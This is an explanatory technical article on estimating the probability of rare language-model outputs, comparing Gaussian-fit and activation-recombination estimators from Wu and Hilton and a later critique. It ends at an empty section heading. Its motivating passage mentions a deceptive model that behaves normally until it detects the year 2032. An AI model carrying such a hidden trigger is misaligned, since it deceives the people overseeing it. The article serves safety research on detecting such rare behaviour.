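# Estimating rare language model outputs by fitting simple distributions to final activations and logits

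## The problem of estimating how often a token wins

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely a machine learning model is to produce a given kind of output when that output is too rare to show up in any sample of practical size. For a language model, the output can be as simple as a single word that it produces on one input in a million or a billion. Researchers in computer vision worked on a version of the problem first. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, defines the problem concretely for language models and compares four estimators using the same amount of compute.

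Two of the four estimators use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a simple probability distribution to its final activations or logits, and calculate how much of that distribution's probability falls where the model would produce the rare output. This works even if the rare output never appears in those runs. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one in that region, where the estimator has little or no data.

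A model that handles a billion inputs would produce an output with a probability of one in ten million about a hundred times. Wu and Hilton also worry that a very rare behaviour can become common under distribution shift, since the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those in training, by accident or because an adversary picks them. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

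### From an input to a single token

A language model works on tokens, short strings such as words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Wu's Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), divides the computation of a transformer, the standard design for language models, into three phases. First, the model replaces each input token with a vector of d numbers from a learned table. Next, a stack of layers transforms these vectors. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. Finally, the model multiplies the vector at the last position, called the final activation, by the unembedding, a learned matrix with one column per vocabulary token.

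Multiplying the final activation by the unembedding matrix gives a list of scores, one per token, called logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the d entries of the final activation. In the models discussed here, d is 512 and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, so 512 numbers determine all 48,262 logits. The distribution of the final activation therefore determines the joint distribution of all the logits.

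In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reuse Wu and Hilton's experiments to test their own estimator. They write out one more step of the model's computation, a rescaling called LayerNorm that the model applies to the vector just before the unembedding. Wu and Hilton take the final activation after LayerNorm, so the logits are a purely linear function of it. Parulekar and Liu's estimator starts from the vector before LayerNorm.

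To choose a token, a model normally converts its logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which gives token i a probability proportional to exp(yᵢ/T), where yᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit, so at temperature 0 the model always chooses the same token for a given input.

The only chance left is in the input. Let D be the input distribution, a formally specified rule for drawing inputs at random, and let t be the target token. Write M(x) for the token the model outputs on input x, and Mᵢ(x) for the logit of token i. The quantity to estimate is

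Pr[M(x) = t] = Pr[Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every other token i], with x drawn from D.

How often a token t wins across inputs is different from the softmax probability of t on a single input. A token that always came a close second would have a sizeable softmax probability on every input, but its probability of winning would be exactly zero. The probability of winning also differs from how often a model gives a harmful answer when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt at a higher temperature, which Parulekar and Liu mention as a related line of work.

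### Why counting fails

The obvious estimator draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each, and returns the fraction for which the model outputs the target token. It works well when the token's probability is much larger than 1/n, but almost always returns zero when the probability is much smaller.

Wu and Hilton allow n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 samples. If the target token has probability 10⁻⁷, the expected number of hits is 0.0066, and the chance of counting none is about 99.3%, which gives an estimate of zero. In the remaining 0.7% of cases the count is nearly always one, which gives an estimate of 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, some 150 times too high. Even for a token with probability 10⁻⁵, the count is zero slightly more than half the time.

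If there are no hits in 65,536 draws, the probability is below roughly 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. Every target probability in Wu and Hilton's experiments is already below that bound, so a count of zero doesn't help tell the targets apart. They note that such a sample cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Taking a larger sample is not much of a solution, because it would have to be very large. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 10% takes around 100 hits, and so a billion runs of the model. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, it takes a hundred billion runs.

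### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution Q, under which the target token wins far more often than under D. It corrects for the change by giving each hit the weight D(x)/Q(x), the input's probability under D divided by its probability under Q. The average weight over all draws, counting misses as zero, has the right expected value for any Q that gives some probability to every triggering input. Suppose that the target wins exactly when three particular positions each hold a particular token, and that each of these tokens independently has probability 1/100 under D. The true probability is then 10⁻⁶. If Q raises each of the three probabilities to 1/2, one draw in eight is a hit on average and each hit has weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the expected average is still 10⁻⁶, but estimating it takes far fewer samples.

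A good Q is hard to find. Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and raises the probability of tokens that, judging by the model's gradients, increase the target logit on average. Their Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses a Markov chain to take a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target logit, so it can pick up combinations of tokens that matter only together. Both methods must sample real inputs that trigger the output, and if they find none, the estimate is zero, as with counting.

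Activation extrapolation draws inputs from D without searching for ones where the target token wins. It records the final activations or logits on those inputs, fits a distribution to them, and computes the probability under the fit that the target logit is highest. Wu and Hilton's simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target logit and the highest one. Their more elaborate Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) recombines parts of activations from different inputs. A single batch of recorded activations can be used for every target token, whereas importance sampling needs a new search for each. However, the data don't directly test the fit in the region where the target token wins. If the real activations stray far from their mean more often than the fitted distribution allows, or in different directions, the estimate will be wrong, and the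 error may be hard to detect from ordinary inputs.

### The test bed

To find out which approach does better, Wu and Hilton needed cases where the event is too rare for the estimators to count and yet somebody knows its probability. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and program code. All three have 512-dimensional activations and the same vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For inputs they wrote down eight distributions:

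| Name | Length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces, weighted by frequency in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
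| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and word pieces |
| icl | 29 | Pairs such as "R for Return", then a random letter and "for" |

To avoid tuning the methods to the test, the researchers ran them on only the first four distributions during development and finalized them before trying the other four.

In all eight input distributions, each position has its own token distribution and tokens are drawn independently. The probability of an input is therefore the product of its token probabilities, which ITGIS requires by definition and which makes MHIS much easier to run. Independence also makes the inputs less realistic. An input from english is a string of unrelated words, and even icl, which has the outline of a sensible prompt, fills its slots at random. GLD and QLD do not need independent tokens. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, points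 out that both could run unchanged on inputs from any source, including text generated by another model.

To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often each token won. For each pairing of model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except that the hex distribution has fewer on the two- and four-layer models. Parulekar and Liu's tallies add up to 2,048 targets for the one-layer model, or 256 for each of the eight distributions, but to 1,951 and 1,927 for the two- and four-layer models, which leaves 159 and 135 for hex.

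Each method can then make about 2¹⁶ model calls per estimate. Wu and Hilton chose this number so that naive sampling would almost never find an input that produces a typical target token, while QLD could still build more than 10⁹ artificial samples, the square of the number of calls.

The reference values are counts too, and the smallest are noisy. Parulekar and Liu calculated that a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should win about 4.3 times in 2³² draws, a count with a relative standard error of about 48%. The error is about 15% at 10⁻⁸ and under 5% at 10⁻⁷. On a logarithmic scale, the noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.19 powers of ten. The errors of the activation-based estimators vary from token to token by 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, so the noise is too small to explain the differences between them, though it blurs comparisons on the rarest tokens. Near the lower edge of the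 range, the true probabilities are also probably somewhat below the recorded ones. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of winning five times or more, which would qualify it for the test with a reference value at least twice too high, and no equally lucky token drops out to compensate.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token outputs are far removed from the outputs people fear. A single unwanted token is easy to block with a filter, and the behaviours that matter would more likely unfold over long stretches of text or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu, whose evidence comes from the same three models, say their findings are untested at the scale of modern systems.

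### Scoring an estimate

Squared error, the usual way to score a numerical estimate, is misleading when the true values span four powers of ten. For example, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ as 10⁻⁷ is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but its squared error is about a hundred times smaller than the 10⁻¹² from estimating 10⁻⁵ as 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is off by only 10%.

Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability p and an estimate q it is

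p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact and positive otherwise, and it depends only on the ratio of p to q, so an error by a given factor weighs the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It does not treat the two directions alike. A tenfold overestimate makes p/q equal to 0.1, and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1, or about 1.4. A tenfold underestimate makes the ratio 10, and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1, or about 6.7. The gap widens quickly from there, because the loss grows with the logarithm of the factor in one direction and with the factor itself in the other. At a factor of a thousand the two losses are about 5.9 and 992, so in an average over many tokens one bad underestimate can outweigh some 700 tenfold overestimates. (ARC's blog post prints the formula with p and q exchanged, which would reverse the asymmetry. The version here is the paper's, and Parulekar and Liu read it the same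 way.)

Wu and Hilton wanted a proper scoring rule, under which an uncertain forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the average of what they believe. A forecaster who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵ should therefore report about 5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the higher value. The best report would be 10⁻⁷ under squared error between logarithms, a common alternative that Wu and Hilton also tried but that is not a proper scoring rule. As a result, an estimator that tends to come out high does better under the Itakura–Saito loss than under a symmetric one, even when its typical error is no smaller.

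The loss is infinite when the estimate is exactly zero, and several of the methods often return zero. To correct for this, Wu and Hilton pass each method's raw outputs x through the function axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss given the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that anyone who actually needed such an estimator would not have those probabilities.

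## A Gaussian fit to the gap between two logits

GLD, which ARC presents as a baseline, reduces the model's behaviour on tens of thousands of inputs to two numbers per target token. For each input x drawn from the input distribution, the estimator runs the model and records the gap

Δₜ(x) = Mₜ(x) − maxᵢ Mᵢ(x),

which is the target token's logit minus the highest logit. A gap of −6 means that the target fell 6 short of the top token. At temperature 1 the model would then choose the top token about 400 times as often as the target. The gap is a better quantity to fit than the target's logit alone, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the winner nor the gap.

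The next step is to compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the recorded gaps. GLD then treats the gap as a Gaussian variable with that mean and standard deviation, and takes the probability that such a variable is zero or more:

Pr[N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0] = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Since μ is negative for a rare token, the answer depends only on z = −μ/σ, the number of standard deviations between the average gap and zero. A z of 4.26 gives a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a z of 6.00 gives 10⁻⁹, so the four powers of ten in Wu and Hilton's test correspond to less than two standard deviations of z.

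### The gap at zero

The definition above is the one Wu and Hilton print, and its maximum is over all tokens, including the target. The gap is therefore never positive, and it is zero exactly when the target has the highest logit. A Gaussian cannot match this exactly, because it gives zero probability to any single value and some probability to positive values, which cannot occur. The formula therefore has to use the Gaussian's total probability at and above zero as the probability that the gap is exactly zero.

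If the maximum leaves out the target, the gap is positive when the target has the largest logit and negative when another token does, and its distribution has no spike or cutoff at zero. Parulekar and Liu define the margin in their own estimator this way. The printed gap is this margin with every positive value replaced by zero.

For rare tokens, the choice has almost no effect on the numbers. The two definitions differ only on inputs where the target has the largest logit, which for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ happens on average 0.66 times in 65,536 inputs. Changing one recorded gap from 0.5 to 0 moves the mean by less than 0.00001. The choice would matter a lot for a token that often has the largest logit, because the gaps under the printed definition would pile up at zero and no Gaussian would fit them. The margin without the target is the more natural quantity for judging whether a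 Gaussian is a reasonable model.

### Small errors in σ

Suppose a token's gap has mean −6 and standard deviation 1.2. Zero is then 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation is 10% larger, at 1.32, zero is 4.55 standard deviations away and the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times higher. If it is 10% smaller, at 1.08, the probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about twenty times lower.

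The same 10% difference in σ is hard to notice in the middle of the distribution. About 32% of inputs have a gap more than 1.2 away from the average when σ = 1.2, compared with about 36% when σ = 1.32.

The reason is the shape of the Gaussian tail. For large z,

Φ(−z) ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

A small relative error δ in σ changes z by about the same proportion. Because the exponent contains z², this changes the exponent by about z²δ. At z = 2, a 1% error in σ changes the probability by about 5%. At z = 5 the change is about 30%, and at z = 6 about 45%. So this kind of estimator becomes more sensitive to errors in σ as the event gets rarer, even if it describes typical inputs equally well.

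The main risk is that the gap isn't Gaussian. In that case, extrapolating from even the exact σ can give the wrong tail probability, and drawing more samples does not fix this. Sampling noise is a smaller problem. If the gap were Gaussian, 65,536 samples would pin down σ to within about 0.3%, which would put the probability estimate off by about 7% at z = 5.

### The formula with four constants

The estimator that Wu and Hilton scored does not compute Φ(μ/σ) directly. It uses

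exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

where a, b, c and ε are constants shared by all the target tokens of an input distribution.

The exponent comes from the tail approximation. Since z = −μ/σ, the term z²/2 equals (μ/(√2·σ))², which matches the formula if a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and ε = 0. The parameter b replaces the remaining factor, 1/(z√(2π)), which varies slowly with z. Setting b to −2.58 and c to 0 reproduces the exact Gaussian probability to within about 17% between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. With these values, the formula is the plain Gaussian estimate in a more convenient form.

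Wu and Hilton do not fix the constants at these values, however. They choose all four to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss across the target tokens, which requires the true probabilities. Each constant gives the estimator a different kind of freedom:

- a stretches or shrinks every token's distance from zero. Lowering it from 0.707 to 0.6 has the same effect as making every σ 18% larger, and at z = 5 it raises the estimate about 33-fold.
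- b multiplies every estimate by the same factor, apart from the floor.
- c adds a floor. A token with μ = −9 and σ = 1.2 has a plain Gaussian probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If its true probability were 10⁻⁹, the loss on that one token would be around 31,000, and a floor of 10⁻⁹ would remove nearly all of it.
- ε limits how extreme the estimate can get for a token whose gap barely varies.

This makes GLD's score hard to interpret as a test of the Gaussian assumption. The estimate depends on the token only through μ and σ, and if ε is small, only through their ratio. The constants determine how that ratio maps to a probability. If the real gaps had heavier tails than a Gaussian, by a similar amount for every token, lowering a would correct most of the error, and the score would barely get worse. The fitted version relies on a weaker assumption, that tokens with similar ratios have similar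 probabilities.

Even with this help, GLD did poorly. Hilton reports that it and naive sampling, the two baselines, performed worst in the comparison. A plausible explanation is that GLD's errors differ from token to token, so no shared correction can remove them, but the ranking alone is not enough to show this.

Parulekar and Liu object to fitted constants that depend on the answers. They reran QLD and the two importance samplers without such constants, but not GLD, so their results don't show how well the plain Gaussian does without fitted constants. They tune their own estimator on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which ordinary sampling can measure. Fitting GLD's constants on such tokens would partly address their objection. But under a Gaussian these tokens have z between about 3.1 and 4.3, and the fitted curve would have to stay accurate up to z = 6.

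### The highest logit changes identity

The best general argument for a Gaussian is that a logit is a weighted sum of 512 activation entries, and sums of many roughly independent terms tend to be close to Gaussian. This argument has two weaknesses even for a single logit. The activation entries may not be independent, and such sums are usually much closer to Gaussian in the middle of the distribution than several standard deviations out.

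The only direct evidence from the people who built the estimators is an informal recollection by Hilton, who gave no figures. He recalls that they first modelled the logits as Gaussian and found that the body of the distribution did not capture the tails, which matter for low probabilities. This led them to QLD. His remark is about the logits, not the gap between them.

A Gaussian may also fit the gap poorly because the highest logit is the maximum of 48,262 logits. If the same token had the highest logit on almost every input, the gap would in effect be the difference between the logits of two fixed tokens, which is again a weighted sum of the activation's entries. But when the top token changes from input to input, the gap is the smallest of many such differences, and the smallest of several Gaussian variables is generally not Gaussian.

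GLD's Gaussian estimate can be much too high even when every logit is Gaussian. Suppose the target's logit is fixed at 0 and two rivals have independent Gaussian logits with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The target's logit exceeds each rival's with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so it exceeds both with probability 10⁻⁹. The gap between the target's logit and the larger rival logit has mean −4.56 and standard deviation 0.83, so zero is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. GLD's estimate is therefore 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 16 times too high.

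The overestimate arises because the gap's distribution is slightly lopsided. An unusually high logit for either rival pushes the gap far below zero, but the gap gets near zero only when both rivals have unusually low logits. The standard deviation averages over the two sides, so the Gaussian fit overestimates how often the gap reaches zero. The lopsidedness would be hard to see in a histogram.

In a real model the rivals' logits are correlated, since they all come from the same 512 numbers. The error in the example would disappear if the two rivals moved together perfectly, and it would grow if there were more than two independent rivals. So the example shows the direction of one kind of error, but not its size in Wu and Hilton's transformers.

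### Inputs that fall into groups

A more serious problem occurs if the inputs fall into distinct groups with different typical gaps. The table below compares three hypothetical tokens. All three have a mean gap of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the plain Gaussian estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for each.

| How the gap varies across inputs | True probability that the target wins | Error of the Gaussian estimate |
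|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
| Two equal groups with means −5.2 and −6.8, each with standard deviation 0.89 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | About 190 times too high |
| 99.9% of inputs with mean −6.00 and standard deviation 1.19, and 0.1% with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.8 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | About 22 times too low |

The true probabilities differ by a factor of more than 4,000. GLD must give all three tokens the same estimate whatever the four constants are, because the constants only act on μ and σ.

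In the second row, much of the overall standard deviation comes from the difference between the groups. A Gaussian treats that variation as if it could continue until the gap reached zero. Within each group the gap varies much less, and even the nearer group's mean is 5.8 standard deviations from zero.

In the third row, one input in a thousand belongs to a group whose gap is much closer to zero. This group supplies nearly all of the probability but has almost no effect on μ and σ, so the fit underestimates the probability. The Itakura–Saito loss is about 18 for this token and about 4 for the one in the second row, even though this token's error factor is much smaller, because the loss penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

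Some of the test distributions look likely to produce groups. Inputs from icl end with a random letter followed by "for", as in "R for". If the model has picked up the pattern, a token that begins with R should have a much smaller gap when the letter is R than when it is anything else. Its gap would then be a mixture of one fairly small group and one large one. Inputs from caps start with either "He" or "She", which could also produce groups for some tokens. These are guesses based on how the inputs are built, and confirming them would require looking at the gaps letter by letter.

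There is some evidence that activations inside language models follow mixtures. *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own*, a LessWrong post, analyzes six models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sentences that varied by subject and by attributes such as being entirely in upper case. Individual activation values followed mixtures, with a main component whose tails were about as heavy as a logistic distribution's, or heavier, and smaller clusters in the tails. The values in these clusters predicted the type of text better than the other values did, as one would expect if the clusters came from distinct groups of inputs. The analysis is informal and covers only single activation values on coherent sentences. A gap between logits combines hundreds of such values, which could smooth out the clusters, so the analysis makes the third row of the table plausible for real models but doesn't show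 that it is common.

Sometimes the problem would be visible in the recorded gaps. In the third row, about 65 of the 65,536 inputs would come from the small group, and about eight gaps would be above −1, while the fitted Gaussian predicts one. Comparing the largest recorded gaps with the Gaussian's predictions would therefore give good reason to distrust the estimate. GLD does not make this comparison, since it keeps only the mean and the standard deviation.

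If the group is rare enough, though, the sample will probably contain none of its inputs. Suppose the target wins on every input in a group that makes up one in a million inputs. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁶, but there is a 94% chance that none of the 65,536 sampled inputs belongs to the group. Even if the recorded gaps fit a Gaussian perfectly, the estimate would be at least three times too low with μ = −6 and σ = 1.2. With the same mean and σ = 1, it would be about 10⁻⁹, at least a thousand times too low.

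## The region of activations where the target token wins

GLD's single gap doesn't capture which tokens compete with the target or how their logits vary together. QLD instead uses the whole final activation v, a vector of 512 numbers. Each activation has a winning token, so the activation space divides into one region per token. The target's region is called its acceptance region, and the target's probability is the chance that a random input's activation lands there.

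### Whitened coordinates

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of how unusual an activation is, because some entries vary much more than others and many vary together. Parulekar and Liu found that, just before LayerNorm, a few entries in these three models vary by orders of magnitude more than the rest, as in large language models. Ordinary distance would mostly reflect those entries.

QLD therefore changes coordinates before measuring anything. Let μ be the mean of the recorded activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair. Take any matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and write

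v = Au + μ, or equivalently u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

The new vector u, called the whitened activation, has mean zero and variance one in every direction, and its components along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Many matrices A satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, but choosing a different one only rotates u, so lengths and angles stay the same.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose that v₁ has mean 6 and variance 4, v₂ has mean 7 and variance 2, and their covariance is 2. One valid A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), which gives

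v₁ = 6 + 2u₁ and v₂ = 7 + u₁ + u₂.

The activation (10, 8) becomes u = (2, −1), and (8, 4) becomes u = (1, −4). The point (8, 4) is closer to the mean than (10, 8) in ordinary distance (3.6 versus 4.1) but farther in whitened distance (4.1 versus 2.2). The two entries tend to rise together, so a high v₁ with a low v₂ is rare.

### One half-space per rival

The target beats rival i when v·(wₜ − wᵢ) > 0, where wₜ and wᵢ are their columns of the unembedding matrix. In whitened coordinates this becomes

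u·gᵢ > −μ·(wₜ − wᵢ), with gᵢ = Aᵀ(wₜ − wᵢ).

This is a linear inequality, so the activations that satisfy it fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The right-hand side is the rival's average lead over the target, and the length of gᵢ is the standard deviation of that lead. If the rival is ahead on average, the boundary's distance from the origin is the right-hand side divided by the length of gᵢ, which is the average lead in standard deviations. This is like GLD's z but for one fixed rival.

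The target token's logit must exceed every other token's, so the acceptance region is the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces, one for each other token. Each half-space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so their intersection is also convex.

The example now has three tokens. The target's logit is always 0, rival X's is v₁, and rival Y's is 2v₂ − v₁. X's logit has mean 6 and standard deviation 2, so in whitened coordinates its boundary is 3 from the origin. Y's logit has mean 8 and standard deviation 2, so its boundary is 4 from the origin. The target wins when u₁ < −3 and u₂ < −4, so the acceptance region is a quarter-plane with its corner at (−3, −4).

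### The shortest accepting vector

The shortest accepting vector runs from the origin to the nearest point of the acceptance region. In the example it is (−3, −4), with length 5. This length is greater than the distance to either boundary, because the target token's logit has to exceed both rival tokens' logits at once.

Wu and Hilton describe the point in this region nearest the mean as the maximum likelihood value of the activation under a Gaussian prior, given that the model outputs the target. In whitened coordinates, a Gaussian's density at u is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the mean and falls as that distance grows. Conditioning on the target winning removes the density outside the region and scales up the rest by a constant, so the densest remaining point is the one nearest the mean.

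The most likely point is still far from typical. Whitening makes the average squared length of u equal to 512, so a typical activation has length around 22.6. If the shortest accepting vector had length 5, nearly all accepted activations would lie far from it, because they would also vary in the hundreds of directions that have little effect on whether the target wins.

QLD uses only the direction of this vector, to split each activation into two parts. Wu and Hilton settled on it after trying several alternatives, and they name two of them:

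- The target's own column of the unembedding, converted to whitened coordinates. This is the direction in which the target's logit rises fastest. It ignores the rivals, which is a serious weakness. Adding the same vector to every column of the unembedding never changes which token wins, but it can point this direction anywhere. In the example the target's column is all zeros, so there is no direction at all.
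- The average of a standard Gaussian restricted to the acceptance region. In the example this is about (−3.28, −4.23), and its direction is within one degree of the shortest accepting vector's. The two can differ much more when the region is lopsided around its nearest point. The average is also harder to compute, since it requires an integral over the region.

### Finding the vector by projection

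Minimizing the length of u subject to 48,261 linear inequalities is a standard quadratic programming problem. Wu and Hilton solve it approximately with a short randomized routine:

1. Start with x at the origin.
2. Pick a random half-space that does not contain x, and move x to the nearest point of that half-space.
3. If x now lies in all the half-spaces, up to a small tolerance, multiply it by 0.99.
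4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. From the 200th step on, return x as soon as it lies in all the half-spaces.

In the example, the routine might move x to X's boundary at (−3, 0) and then to Y's boundary at (−3, −4). The second point is already the answer, but only because the two boundaries are perpendicular.

Suppose instead that the two conditions are u₁ ≥ 4 and 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ ≥ 4. From the origin, x moves to (4, 0) and then to (4.96, 1.28), which satisfies both. That point has length 5.12, but the point of the region nearest the origin is (4, 2), with length 4.47. Projection alone finds a point in the region, but not necessarily the nearest one. Each multiplication by 0.99 shrinks x slightly out of the region, and the next projection brings it back a little closer to (4, 2). After about 47 rounds x reaches this corner, and its length then stays within a fraction of a percent of 4.47.

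Wu and Hilton's full problem is much larger, and 200 steps may not be enough for it. If x first enters the acceptance region after more than 200 steps, the routine returns that point without shrinking it. Wu notes that the routine always finishes well before its limit of 20,000 steps, but we can't tell from that how often the vector it returns is too long. The tolerance in step 3 also matters. According to Parulekar and Liu, an error in how the public code applied it made QLD's published scores somewhat worse.

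The routine uses only A, μ and the unembedding matrix and never runs the model, so it takes negligible compute compared with the 65,536 model runs.

### What a Gaussian fit would imply

If the whitened activations were Gaussian, the length of the shortest accepting vector, usually written β, would set an upper bound on the target's probability.

Let u* be the point of the region nearest the origin, at distance β, and let P be the plane through u* perpendicular to the line from the origin to u*. No point of the region lies on the origin's side of P. If one did, the segment from u* to that point would stay in the region, by convexity, and points on it near u* would be closer to the origin than u*, a contradiction. A standard Gaussian has variance one along any direction, so it falls beyond P with probability Φ(−β), which is therefore an upper bound on the probability of the region.

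In the example, β = 5 and the ceiling is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The exact Gaussian probability is Φ(−3) × Φ(−4), or 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times lower. GLD's estimate is 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the ceiling.

With more rivals, the ceiling can be far above the true probability. The table shows hypothetical cases in which the shortest accepting vector always has length 5, so the ceiling is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. In each case, every rival's boundary is equally far from the origin, and the rivals' leads over the target are independent.

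| Number of rivals | Distance to each boundary | Share of inputs on which the target beats a given rival | Gaussian probability that it beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 25 | 1 | 16% | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 | 0.5 | 31% | About 10⁻⁵¹ |

Some rivals lower the probability without changing β. Suppose the target beats a certain rival on half of all inputs, independently of the other rivals. That rival's boundary passes through the origin and u*, so adding the rival halves the probability but doesn't move the nearest point. Ten such rivals would reduce the probability about a thousandfold.

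The target's leads over real rival tokens are far less independent than this. At most 512 of the 48,261 leads can be mutually uncorrelated, and tokens with similar meanings probably have similar logits. If all the leads rose and fell together, the upper bound would be exact. Real cases fall between these extremes, and β alone isn't enough to determine where.

The ceiling is more useful as a test of the Gaussian assumption. If a token's measured probability is clearly above its Φ(−β), no Gaussian fit to the activations can account for it, and checking this doesn't require integrating over the region. For example, a token with β = 5 and a measured probability of 10⁻⁵ would be about 35 times above its ceiling. The test can't confirm the assumption, because a token below its ceiling could still have very non-Gaussian activations. It also needs an accurate β. The projection routine can return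 a vector that is too long, which would make the ceiling look lower than it is.

Structural engineers use the same geometry to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. In the first-order reliability method, they convert uncertain loads and material strengths into independent standard Gaussian variables and find the point of the failure region nearest the origin, called the design point. They then replace the region's boundary with a plane through that point and estimate the failure probability as Φ(−β), where β is the point's distance from the origin. This works well when the boundary is nearly flat around the design point, but poorly for an acceptance region with many boundaries meeting near its closest point. Engineers face a similar difficulty with systems that fail only when several components fail together. The failure region is then also an intersection, and approximating it with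 one plane can badly overstate the probability.

### LayerNorm and the surface it imposes

LayerNorm, which these models apply just before the unembedding, can output almost none of the points in the 512-dimensional space. The whitened picture ignores this and treats every point as a possible activation. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's 512 entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then usually multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset.

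After the division, the entries add up to zero and their squares add up to 512. Each vector therefore lies on a sphere of radius √512, or about 22.6, in a 511-dimensional subspace. The gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the offsets move its centre. Wu and Hilton record QLD's activations after LayerNorm, so they all lie on the surface of this ellipsoid.

The activations don't vary in the direction perpendicular to the flat slice, so Σ and A have no inverses, which is a problem for whitening. Wu and Hilton add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before computing A. This makes A invertible, whether or not LayerNorm was their reason for doing it.

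Because of the curvature, a Gaussian fit assigns probability to points that no input can reach. If we ignore the gains and offsets, no activation can go farther than 22.6 in any direction. In a direction where the activations have mean zero and standard deviation 5, which accounts for about 5% of their total squared length, that limit is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian gives the region beyond it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶, when the true probability is zero. Wu and Hilton test probabilities in this range.

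A modelled activation can lie off the surface without changing which token wins, because multiplying v by a positive number multiplies all the logits by that number. For example, an activation that is 10% too long gives the same token as the correctly scaled one, so errors in length matter only when they come with errors in direction.

The shortest accepting vector may lead to an activation that LayerNorm rules out. If scaling never changes the winner, every acceptance region narrows to a tip at v = 0, where all the logits are tied at zero. For every token, β is therefore at most the whitened distance from the mean activation to v = 0. In the two-dimensional example, the nearest point (−3, −4) is this tip. Shrinking the whole activation towards zero can be a short route to making the target win, because it shrinks every rival's lead, but LayerNorm does not let a real input do this. How much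 this matters in the three transformers depends on how far v = 0 is from the mean in whitened terms. It would distort β directly, and QLD only through the choice of direction.

Parulekar and Liu avoid the surface by working with the vector a from before LayerNorm, which can in principle be anywhere in the space. Their sampler moves a around freely and applies LayerNorm each time it computes the logits. The price is that the acceptance region may no longer be convex. Before LayerNorm, the condition for beating rival i has the form

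ℓᵢ·a + cᵢ s(a) > 0,

where ℓᵢ is a fixed vector, s(a) is the standard deviation of the entries of a, and cᵢ comes from the learned offsets. If cᵢ is zero, this is an ordinary half-space. If cᵢ is positive, the set is not convex, and both the projection routine and the Φ(−β) ceiling lose their justification. GA-AMLS can tolerate this because it only has to compute the target's margin at one point at a time.

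## Recombining parts of activations from different inputs

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation in a batch into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. The target token may have the highest logit only when both parts are unusual on the same input. If each part is unusual in the required way on one input in 30,000, independently of the other, both will be unusual on about one input in a billion, and a sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly contain no such input. But the sample will probably contain each unusual part on some input, and QLD can combine them.

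### The procedure

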